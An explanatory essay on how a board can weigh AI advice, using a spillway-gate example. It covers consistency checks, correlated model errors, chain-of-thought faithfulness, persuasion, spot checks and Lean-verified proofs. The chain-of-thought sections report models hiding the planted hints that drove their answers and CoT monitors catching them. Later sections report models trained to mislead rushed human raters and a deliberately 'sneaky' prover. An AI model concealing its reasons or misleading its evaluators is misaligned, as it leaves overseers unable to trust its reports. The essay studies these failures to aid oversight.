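The answer to one question can also limit the answers to others. If the advisor gives a 30% chance that the gate will jam this year, it can't consistently give a 20% chance that it will jam within two years.

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed using such constraints to find mistakes in systems that know more than the people testing them. They found a chess engine that evaluated equivalent positions differently. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would improve and worsen over time, although a record can only improve. A model acting as a judge granted one defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to his criminal record.

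The chess engine plays better than any human despite its contradictions, so an advisor can occasionally contradict itself and still be far better at the task than the person who notices. A contradiction shows that at least one of the advisor's answers is wrong, but not that the decision-maker's own answer is better.

Paleka and others later measured how serious a contradiction is by how much guaranteed profit someone could make from it. Suppose a model gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning an election. It should then be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the first wins, and 60 cents for a similar ticket on the second. Someone who sells it both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out at most a dollar, so they make at least 20 cents whoever wins.

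*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2025) reported that models with fewer and smaller contradictions also tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known. This is encouraging for anyone who needs advice about the distant future, because they can check consistency today. But the relationship might weaken if people rely on it heavily, because developers could train a model to avoid contradictions without making it more accurate.

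### Why a contradiction counts for more than a repeated answer

Suppose the board asks a hundred yes-or-no questions in two wordings each, and the advisor contradicts itself on 20 of them. Every contradictory pair contains one wrong answer, so at least 20 of the 200 answers are wrong, and the advisor can't be more than 90% accurate. If it never contradicts itself, the board can't set such a limit, because anywhere from none to all of the 200 answers could be right.

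Suppose the advisor has reported a fault in the gate, and the board now puts the chance of a fault at 32%. The board then rephrases the question and asks again. If the gate is faulty, the advisor repeats its answer 98% of the time. If the report was a false alarm, the advisor still repeats it 90% of the time, because whatever misled it the first time will probably mislead it again. A repeated answer is therefore weak evidence. Its likelihood ratio is 98/90, or 1.09, which raises the chance of a fault from 32% to 34%. A reversed answer has a ratio of 2/10 and lowers the chance from 32% to about 9%.

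An advisor can have a good reason to change its mind. If the board mentions the grinding noise and the advisor revises its estimate, it is answering a new question with more evidence. An advisor that never changed its estimates would be ignoring what people told it. Courts similarly allow an agency to abandon an old view when it has a good reason. Changes are suspicious when there is no new evidence behind them. In an example from Good Judgment, its forecasters barely changed their forecasts about the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, when there was news but no actual signal from the bank, and they turned out to be right.

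Changes that the board could have predicted are also a bad sign. If the advisor gives a 32% estimate today and everyone knows it will give 50% after reading the maintenance log, it should already give 50%. On average, a good forecaster's upward and downward revisions roughly cancel out, because its current estimate already accounts for what it expects to learn.

### How much is a second AI's agreement worth?

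Agreement between advisors is much weaker evidence when they make the same mistakes, and Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies often do. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how much models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy alone would produce, and found more overlap among more capable models. Models that graded other models' work also gave higher marks to those whose mistakes resembled their own, which is a problem for using one AI system to check another.

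In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested juries of small models. They gave sixteen models, each able to run on a single graphics card, the reference answers to maths, science and common-sense questions and had them judge whether other models' answers were correct. They then formed every possible jury of three from the five best judges, with each jury deciding by majority vote. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%. If the members of that jury had made unrelated mistakes, the majority would have been right about 97% of the time. The researchers conclude that the top judges share most of their errors.

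Errors in the automatic marking may explain part of this. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the best judges all scored between 79% and 80%, although they could see the right answer. Some of their correct judgments may have been marked wrong. According to the paper, the marking may misclassify a small fraction of cases. If this happened often, the juries had less room to improve than the figures suggest.

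A short formula shows what shared errors do to the value of extra advisors. Suppose *n* equally accurate, unbiased advisors each estimate a quantity with an average squared error of σ², and the errors of any two of them have correlation *r*. The average of their estimates has a squared error of

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1 + (n-1)r\right]$$

With *k* independent advisors it would be σ²/*k*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent advisors that the group is worth:

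$$k = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

If *r* is 0.6, ten advisors are worth 10/6.4, or about 1.6 independent ones. A hundred are worth about 1.66, and no number can be worth more than 1/*r*, which is about 1.67. The 0.6 is only an illustration, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reported higher correlations between three companies' models. At 0.78, the middle of the reported range, three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones.

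The formula also assumes that all the advisors are equally good. When they aren't, the weaker ones can make a larger group do worse than a smaller one. In the summer 2026 tournament, a team of all 274 bots finished 12 points per question behind the professionals, while Wilson reports that the team of the ten best was almost level with them.

Suppose the board consults a second AI system about the gate. Like the first, it flags 90% of faulty gates and 10% of sound ones, but when the first system is wrong about a gate, the second makes the same mistake 60% of the time. If the second system also flags the gate, the chance of a fault rises from 32% to 43%. It would rise to 81% if the two systems' errors were unrelated. If the second system does not flag the gate, the two results cancel out because the systems are equally accurate, and the chance of a fault returns to 5%.

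The board might get more help from a less accurate advisor who makes different mistakes. Suppose the caretaker at the dam is right about 70% of faulty gates and 70% of sound ones, and his errors are independent of the AI system's. If he also thinks the gate is faulty, his agreement has a likelihood ratio of 70/30 and raises the chance of a fault from 32% to just over 52%, a larger increase than the second AI system's agreement produced.

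## How much does it help when the advisor gives its reasons?

So far the board has treated the advisor's report as a verdict without reasons, but AI systems also explain themselves, often at length. Suppose the report on the spillway gate comes with ten pages of reasoning. If the board finds a mistake in those pages, or sees clearly what the answer is based on, it learns something about the gate. It doesn't learn anything about the gate just by being convinced, because the reasoning behind a false report can convince people too.

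### Does the reasoning show what drove the answer?

The leading models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Many researchers treat it as a record of how the model reached its conclusion. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimated that 244 of a thousand recent papers using chains of thought also presented them as a way to understand the model. Among the medical AI papers, 16 of 42 did.

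Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects what drove the answer. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested this by planting irrelevant cues in prompts, such as a remark that an expert favoured one option. The cues changed the models' answers, but the explanations never mentioned them. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, altered the reasoning, for instance by inserting mistakes, to see whether the answer would change. The answers depended heavily on the written reasoning in some tasks and very little in others.

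Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the answer. Young reports that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in only 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. He ran a similar test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and they had little to do with a model's size and more to do with the kind of hint.

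| What the hint told the model | Answers it changed | Reasoning acknowledged it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

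These percentages depend a lot on the counting method. Young had another AI model judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint, which gave 53.9% for the professor hint. A looser method, which accepted any reasoning containing certain keywords, gave 97.3%. It seems the models nearly always mentioned the professor but often presented the answer as the result of their own analysis. If a board member tells the advisor that the chief engineer suspects a fault, the advisor may likewise mention the engineer in its explanation but conceal how much his opinion mattered.

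The board may also see only the finished report, not the chain of thought. In a rough keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For one OpenAI model, the count found them in 93% of the chains of thought and none of the final answers.

Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary prompts, though less of it in models trained to reason at length. Training can also make the problem worse. In an experiment in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a model learned arithmetic from problems that came with hints, 75% of which were correct. Ordinary training taught it to follow even the wrong hints, usually without mentioning them. Four changes to the training method made the model mention them much more often, so developers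 have some control over the problem.

### Incomplete reasoning can still be informative

A reasonable reply is that people don't need a full account of a model's reasoning, only enough to notice when something has gone wrong. METR, which evaluates AI systems, makes this case in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It points out that a model can use a hint like "the answer is A" without writing anything down. If using the hint takes several steps of calculation, though, the model needs to work through them in its chain of thought, so they should show up there.

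METR gave three models maths problems they couldn't solve, along with clues to the answers. In 21,272 runs the clue was too complex to use without written working. METR found at most three of these in which the reasoning contained neither the working nor any mention of the clue. A second AI model, which never saw the clues, read the reasoning and detected 99.3% of the cases where a model had used one. It wrongly flagged 3.8% of honest solutions. METR needed an unusual prompt to get the models to use the clues reliably, and acknowledges that this may have made them mention the clues more than they otherwise would.

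The result holds up fairly well on newer models. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on science questions that each could usually answer correctly. They planted hints that either stated a wrong answer openly or required a calculation to find it. With open hints, GPT-5.5 gave the planted answer without disclosing the hint 38 percentage points more often than it chose that answer with no hint. With hints that needed calculation, the difference was only 5 points. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of the harder hints but almost always disclosed doing so. The experiment can't rule out that some models ignored the harder hints only because they couldn't decode them.

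There is also evidence that models settle some things before they write a word. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) reports predicting whether a model would use a hint from its internal activity alone, before any reasoning appeared. These predictions were as good as those of an AI monitor that read the entire chain of thought.

A faithful chain of thought could help the board mainly by lowering *m*, the chance that the report is slanted. Suppose *m* starts at 10%, which caps the likelihood ratio of a report of a fault at 10. If a detector as good as METR's found no sign of slant in the reasoning, *m* would fall below 0.1% and the cap would rise above 1,000. The board could then become nearly certain, provided the advisor was accurate enough.

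METR's figures probably don't apply here. METR could detect the use of even the simple clues because a model that copies the answer to a hard maths problem leaves out the working. An advisor slanted towards calling gates faulty leaves no such gap, because it has nothing to calculate and can find something worrying to write about almost any old gate. If the detector caught only half of slanted reports, a clean result would lower *m* from 10% to about 5.5% and raise the cap to only 18.

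### Explanations that let people check the answer

An unfaithful explanation can still be useful. If the advisor points to a crack in the gate and the crack is there, it hardly matters how the advisor came to suspect it. A formal proof is the extreme case, because its validity doesn't depend at all on how the advisor found it.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve decisions about individual cases only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer, and that their faithfulness is largely irrelevant. Their best example is a maze. Solving one can take a long time, but if an AI system says that a path exists and highlights it, anyone can trace it to check whether it crosses a wall. If it does, that path fails, but the system may still be right that a path exists, because there may be another one.

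Researchers have mostly tested a different kind of explanation, which usually lists the factors that influenced the system most, such as the words that made it classify a review as fake. Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from earlier studies and asked whether people with AI advice and explanations did better than both people alone and the AI alone. In 24 of the results, the explanation didn't let people verify the answer. Of those, 21 showed no improvement, and in the other three people did as well with just the AI's answer and its confidence. In the remaining five results, people could verify the answer, and all five showed an improvement. Those tasks included mazes, trivia and questions about Wikipedia articles.

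The split is suspiciously neat. Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and they already knew how the studies had turned out. Their account would be more convincing if they had predicted the results in advance.

Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people classify the sentiment of texts and answer logic questions with an AI system's help. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether it was right or wrong. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found in experiments with mazes that explanations did reduce over-reliance when they made the system's answers easy to check.

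An explanation of the kind that Bansal tested can still raise people's accuracy without making them better at spotting mistakes. Suppose an AI system is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, and people accept 80% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. They will be right 77% of the time. If explanations raise both acceptance rates by ten points, people will be right 85% of the time, but they would have been right 90% of the time by agreeing with everything. If the system were right on only 30% of the questions, the same explanations would lower their accuracy from 59% to 55%.

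So the board should care whether it can check the explanation it gets. It can look up page 12 of the maintenance log to confirm that the gate took 90 seconds to open in March and 140 in September, but it has nowhere to look up a claim that motor current contributed 40% to the finding and vibration 25%. Someone still has to know that a slowing gate is a bad sign, but a caretaker might know that, and then the board would not be relying on the advisor for everything. As with the mazes, this works better in one direction, because a photograph of a crack can show that the gate has a fault but no photograph can show that the whole gate is sound.

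### Good reasons, bad reasons and no reasons

If people gave weight to good arguments, a recommendation should persuade them more when it comes with good reasons than when it comes with none. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tested this with 663 people in the UK. Participants judged a moral dilemma, used a chatbot for a while, saw its recommendation and then judged the dilemma again. In one dilemma, someone has agreed to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 but then learns it would sell for $300 online.

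The chatbot always recommended the selfish option. One group of participants saw sensible reasons for it, and another saw filler that restated the dilemma. A third saw absurd reasons, such as that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated at the lower price. The sensible reasons persuaded people no more than the filler did. On a 100-point scale, people moved about 7 points towards the selfish option after reading the filler and about 7 points away from it after reading the absurd reasons. Landes and colleagues had not predicted that the absurd reasons would backfire, and they say this result should be treated with caution. They think people check only that advice "seems good enough" and then defer to it.

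The chatbot's recent record mattered even less. In an earlier experiment with 490 people, some participants first got ridiculous advice from the chatbot, such as using daily interpretive dance to deal with lazy teammates. They trusted it far less than participants who got sensible advice did, but its next recommendation influenced them just as much.

The experiment does not show that people ignore reasons altogether. The good reasons probably told participants little they hadn't already considered, such as that $300 is more than $200. The experiment could also have missed a small effect. Reasons for technical advice, by contrast, often contain facts that the decision-maker didn't know.

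New facts persuade people, at least about politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 AI models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in the UK. Models told to supply facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 percentage points on average, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. According to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), the density of checkable claims accounted for about half of the explainable differences in persuasiveness between models.

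But Hackenburg and colleagues also checked the accuracy of over 466,000 of these claims, and found that the prompts and training methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. This doesn't prove that falsehoods persuade better than truths, because a model pushed to produce more facts may run out of true ones and add false ones that persuade nobody. When told to use facts, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and the average conversation lasted nine minutes, which is too short for anyone to check that many. People may be trusting the model more because it makes claims they could check, without checking them.

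The truth might still have an advantage if false claims were harder to defend. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, looked for this advantage using two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. Students in a trial run got only 47% of them right. Participants discussed some of the questions with an AI system told to argue for a particular answer. Arguing for the truth helped only when participants were already very confident of their own answer. When participants got no feedback on the right answers, an assistant that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, while one that had always been right persuaded them 38% of the time.

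That is discouraging for the board, since people usually ask for advice when they aren't confident. But the questions were deliberately counterintuitive and participants couldn't look anything up, so a board with a week and a maintenance log to check should do better.

### Training a system to win approval

Developers often train models to give answers that people rate highly. If raters can't tell a right answer from a convincing one, this might teach a model to be convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then asked people to judge the results within three to ten minutes. Training raised human approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly improved correctness. In one version of the story task, the share of wrong answers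 that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%. The trained models invented or cherry-picked evidence, and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tended to run.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems with the original study's training. The code had cut the stories so short that in more than 85% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer, and the system that scored its answers wasn't given the stories. With both problems, the model could improve its score only by sounding better. When they fixed these problems and switched to a newer model in one of the three set-ups, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

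The criticism greatly weakens the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading. But Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the part with human judges, which matters most to a decision-maker. Whatever made the models argue so well for wrong answers, people with a few minutes to spare accepted more of them. The conditions that Chandna and colleagues call unrealistic can also occur outside a laboratory. An advisor is in much the same position as Wen's models if it has too little information about a gate and its customers rate its reports without ever opening the gate.

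### What is left of "power to persuade"?

In *Skidmore*, the Supreme Court told judges to weigh an agency's opinion by its power to persuade. If this means how convincing a judge finds the opinion, the test works only when correct opinions convince judges more often than incorrect ones do. Being convinced is evidence like any other, and its strength is the likelihood ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{convinced} \mid \text{the claim is true})}{P(\text{convinced} \mid \text{the claim is false})}$$

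The board could estimate this ratio by having an AI system write reports on forty old gates whose condition engineers have since established. The system would argue for the right finding on twenty gates and the wrong finding on the other twenty. Suppose the board's members, without knowing which are which, find 16 of the correct reports and 8 of the incorrect ones convincing. The ratio is 2, so finding the current report convincing should raise the chance of a fault from 32% to about 49%. If a more eloquent system convinces them with 18 of the correct reports and 15 of the incorrect ones, the ratio is 1.2 and the chance rises only to 36%. The second system convinces the board more often, but being convinced by it is weaker evidence of a fault. Forty reports would give only a rough estimate, though probably a better one than the board's own sense of how easily it is fooled.

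The justices expected more of an agency's opinion than that it convince a judge. They listed thoroughness, valid reasoning and consistency, and opposing lawyers can dispute the opinion in court. An AI advisor's explanation may go unchallenged, and the board can judge its validity only where it can follow and check the steps. The board should give reason weight to those steps. It has to take the rest of the ten pages on the advisor's word, so the ceiling set by the chance of slant still applies to them.

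## When can a claim be checked without trusting the advisor?

If the board can test a claim for itself, it matters much less whether the advisor was careless or biased.

Testing an answer is often far easier than finding it. Suppose you want two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633. If you try dividing by each prime number in turn, you will succeed on the 24th attempt, with 89. If someone tells you the answer is 89 × 97, you can check it with one multiplication, without having to trust them.

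It's harder to check that something doesn't exist. If someone tells you that 8,641 is prime, they have no pair of factors to show you, and the obvious check is to divide it by each of the 24 primes below its square root. You could never finish checking infinitely many cases one by one, but a proof reduces a claim about them to a finite number of steps that someone can check.

### From proofs to one-off judgments

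Technical claims fall into a rough order of checkability.

| Kind of claim | How to check it | What the check leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formal proof | Have a computer check every step | Whether the formal statement means what people think it means |
| Running code | Run it on cases with known answers | Cases that nobody tried |
| Prediction soon tested | Wait for the outcome | Whether the advisor was right by luck |
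| Laboratory result | Repeat the experiment | Whether the result holds outside the laboratory |
| Long-range or one-off judgment | Check the data and arithmetic behind it | The judgment itself |

The order has exceptions. For example, a short program can be easier to check than a theorem with thousands of lines of definitions. A single piece of advice can also contain several kinds of claim. The utility's advisor might offer code that calculates the load on the gate, predict how the gate will behave at Friday's test, and judge that it won't last another thirty years.

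The board can learn more from such a report by asking for claims from higher in the table. Suppose the advisor predicts that the gate will take at least 150 seconds to open on Friday, and the manufacturer's records show that 80% of faulty gates are this slow but only 10% of sound ones. If the gate is that slow, the likelihood ratio is 8, and the chance of a fault rises from 32% to 79%. The extra confidence comes from the gate's opening time and the manufacturer's records, so the board doesn't need to trust the advisor more than before.

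### How people checked the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to how the prime numbers are spread out. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros are complex numbers with real part 1/2.

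The proof was 17 million lines long. Someone reading a line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish it, yet other mathematicians and programmers certified it as correct the next day.

They could do this because Alpöge had written the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A program called the kernel checks that every step in a Lean proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. Langley (2026) points out in *We have proof automation now* that once the statement of a theorem is right, it matters in principle only that a proof exists, not what it contains.

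In *Palomar* (2026), Tao lists three things people still have to confirm themselves: that the proof passes the checker, that it adds no extra assumptions, and that the formal statement matches the claim in ordinary language. The last of these is easy to get wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide from a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right. It states that no natural numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when *n* is 3 or more. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false, and Lean would reject any proof of it. A different mistake could turn a famous conjecture into a trivial statement, and Lean would accept a proof of that statement.

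For the Riemann hypothesis, the formal statement was already available. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had reported adding it to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, more than a year before the proof appeared. It fits on one line:

$$\zeta(s) = 0,\quad s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\},\quad s \neq 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathrm{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

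Neither Alpöge nor Claude could have worded the statement to suit the proof. They could in theory have tampered with the definitions behind it, but Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that all 8,322 Mathlib files matched the official copies byte for byte.

The proof could also have relied on hidden assumptions. Lean lets an author declare an axiom, a statement it accepts without proof, so someone could declare the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and here it listed only the three standard ones that ordinary mathematics in Lean uses.

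The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers checked the proof using four tests that Xena had published eight days before it came out. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Volunteers also put Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis in a separate file, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. They worked from an exported copy so any malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

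The number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks on his university's computers. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled, and that Lean's kernel and a separately written one found no errors. On 25 November a group at Anthropic posted a version of only about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein ran that version through six kernels in five hours, and all of them accepted it.

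Accepting the proof required almost no trust in its source, and it would have deserved the same belief if Goldman's nine-year-old had posted it. Anyone who hasn't run the checks has to trust the people who have, but they worked separately, used different tools and published instructions for repeating the checks. Sutherland's quickest check took under four minutes on a large computer.

Mathematicians know that the theorem is true, but it may be a while before many of them can explain why. Rubinstein has also been writing an account that people can read, but the draft of 22 November was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't fully prove.

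### When "checked in Lean" means less

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena estimates that in 38 of 290 cases the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. A reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code would wrongly think the proof of the conjecture had been checked in Lean.

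Sometimes the statement itself is too long to check easily. The company Axiom had its AI prove the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The meaning of the formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. That is reasonable, because a badly worded version would probably be false and therefore unprovable, but it is much weaker evidence than people had for the statement of the Riemann hypothesis.

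Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that an AI system translating a written proof into Lean may change the argument until Lean accepts it. The Lean proof then doesn't show whether the written one is correct. They argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. They also show that no computer program can faithfully translate all mathematical writing.

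This matters to someone who wants to learn from the written argument or adapt it, but less to someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true, because they can ignore the written proof and check the formal statement. Bastounis and colleagues' general result also doesn't prevent people from getting a particular one-line statement right.

### Claims that people can check only in part

Formal proofs can cover software as well as mathematics. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 widely used open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that 239 test programs will finish without a crash or memory error. The proofs apply only to inputs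 under 64 megabytes and to a mathematical model of one kind of processor and operating system.

Within those limits, the proofs are better than any amount of testing because they cover every input, not just the ones someone thought to try. But a decision-maker could easily read too much into them. If the utility's gate-control software had a proof like this, the board would know that the software wouldn't crash on inputs of ordinary size, but not whether it opened the gate at the right water level.

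Laboratory tests can also make up for an unreliable advisor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes proteins that its models designed to bind to five chosen targets. In *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (2026), Faisal reports that 35 of the 322 designs tested (10.9%) showed evidence of binding, and that specialised biology tools still handled some key steps.

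A biologist can tolerate a model whose protein designs bind only 11% of the time, because laboratory tests identify the ones that do. An advisor with the same success rate on gates would be useless to the board if the board couldn't open them. At 10.9%, testing 20 designs gives about a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds, if each design has the same independent chance. Once one has bound, it hardly matters how often the others failed. However, the test shows only whether a protein binds to its target, and one that does is still a long way from being a drug.

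Sometimes only the less interesting part of a claim is easy to check. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists use to edit genes. Other biologists can check the resemblance by comparing the sequences themselves. But CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) that the system's function was still unknown in early October. The resemblance might suggest what the enzymes do, but only experiments can confirm it.

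### Checking some of the steps

No kernel can check a report about a spillway gate, and the board may not have time to check all of it by hand. Suppose the report has 100 steps, such as sums, measurements and references to the maintenance log, and the board picks 20 at random. If one step is faulty, the board has a 20% chance of picking it. If five are faulty, the chance of finding at least one is

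$$1 - \frac{80}{100} \times \frac{79}{99} \times \frac{78}{98} \times \frac{77}{97} \times \frac{76}{96} \approx 68\%$$

Each fraction is the chance that another faulty step is among the 80 the board didn't check, given that the earlier ones were too.

Spot checks are fairly good at catching careless work but are likely to miss a single mistake. Suppose the board thinks there is a 10% chance that exactly one of the report's 100 steps is faulty and a 90% chance that none are. After 20 clean checks, the chance of a faulty step falls only to 8.2%. The board would have to check 95 steps to have a 95% chance of catching a single faulty one.

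Whether one missed fault matters depends on the structure of the argument. If each step depends on the one before, as in a proof, a single fault leaves the conclusion unsupported, though it may still be true. A sign error led to the retraction of three of OpenAI's papers, none of which had come with Lean code.

A report can also offer several independent reasons for the same conclusion. Suppose the advisor infers a fault from a crack, a slow opening time and an odd vibration, and the vibration turns out to come from a nearby pump. The board should lower its confidence somewhat, and perhaps look harder at the other two reasons, but they still support the conclusion. The board should therefore first identify the steps the conclusion can't do without. It can check all of those and a random selection of the others.

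The calculations also assume that the board recognises a faulty step when it sees one. If it recognises only half of the faulty steps it checks, its chance of catching a single fault drops from 20% to 10%. The advisor also must not know in advance which steps the board will check, because a slanted advisor could then put the fault in a step the board won't check.

Spot checks work better over many reports. If an advisor slips one faulty step into each of ten reports and the board checks a fifth of the steps in each, the board has an 89% chance of catching at least one. It may have acted on several of the bad reports by then, but it will know to stop trusting the advisor.

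### Training models to write for a weaker checker

Fok and Weld argued that explanations help people to the extent that they let people verify the answer, so it would be useful to train models to write answers that are easy to verify. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues tried this on school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They first found that training a model only to get the right answer could make its solutions harder for people to check.

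The researchers then trained three models against each other in rounds. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A "helpful" model earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" model earned them for incorrect solutions that it accepted. The verifier kept learning from the sneaky model's incorrect solutions, so it became harder to fool. As training went on, people with limited time also judged the helpful model's solutions more accurately, although the models weren't trained on human judgments.

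This is a promising answer to the problem Wen and colleagues described, in which models learned to convince people who couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones. Kirchner and colleagues avoided that by rewarding the helpful model only when it was both convincing and correct. But this required problems with known answers, which the people who most need help with checking usually don't have. The method also made the sneaky model better at misleading people, who got worse at judging its solutions. And the helpful model gained less accuracy than one trained only for correctness.

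Later work extended the idea to problems where a correct final answer isn't enough. DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trained a verifier to find mistakes in written proofs, then used its scores to train a model that wrote them. The verifier could earn full marks by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing mistakes, so DeepSeek added a step to check that the mistakes were real. This verifier was no weaker than the model it checked, so the work is less useful for judging whether people could follow the proofs.

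Mathematicians have increasingly had AI systems write proofs for Lean instead. Neither a confident tone nor fatigue affects Lean's checking. But proofs written for Lean may not suit human readers, as the 17 million lines show. Most of what the utility's board needs to know about the gate can't be written as a theorem, so the board would be better off with an advisor trained the way Kirchner and colleagues suggest.

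### The cost of checking

One objection to relying on checks is that most decision-makers lack the time or skill to carry them out. In the past, this was true even of experts. Hales recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years' worth of human work. Langley cites the verified operating system kernel seL4, whose engineers spent about ten times as long on proofs as on designing and writing the software.

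AI has made formal proofs far faster to write. Hales notes that Anthropic's system produced 13 million lines proving Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Checking such proofs can still take a lot of computing power. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at that proof, his computer ran out of memory, and he couldn't compile the code until the company gave him access to a 96-core machine. Using the company's machine doesn't cast doubt on the theorem, but ideally a checker wouldn't depend on the company whose work he is checking.

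When many people want to know the same thing, they can share the effort of checking it. Tao's *Palomar* announces a public registry of theorems verified in Lean, so that readers who don't know Lean can benefit from checks by people who do. Almost nobody else is interested in the board's gate, so the board will have to pay for its own engineer. It can spend less by asking the advisor which single observation would best show that the report was wrong, and having the engineer check that first. A biased advisor might suggest a useless test, so the engineer should also choose a second one.

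### When the checker is also an AI

The other objection is that AI may have built or operated the checking tools. Claude had helped find the proof, and both Rubinstein and Sutherland ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), de Moura, who created Lean, explains that Claude also wrote one of the checkers, con-leche, and proved it consistent, under heavy human supervision. If the board asked its advisor to write a program that certified the advisor's own reports, the board would rightly give the certificate little weight.

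People can also check con-leche itself. Lean's official kernel, which predates con-leche, verified the proof that con-leche is consistent. That proof assumes, as most mathematicians do, that standard set theory is consistent. De Moura acknowledges that con-leche could still go wrong because of a bug in the software that turns its code into a running program. Its developers therefore made a second version in another programming language, where the same bug is very unlikely.

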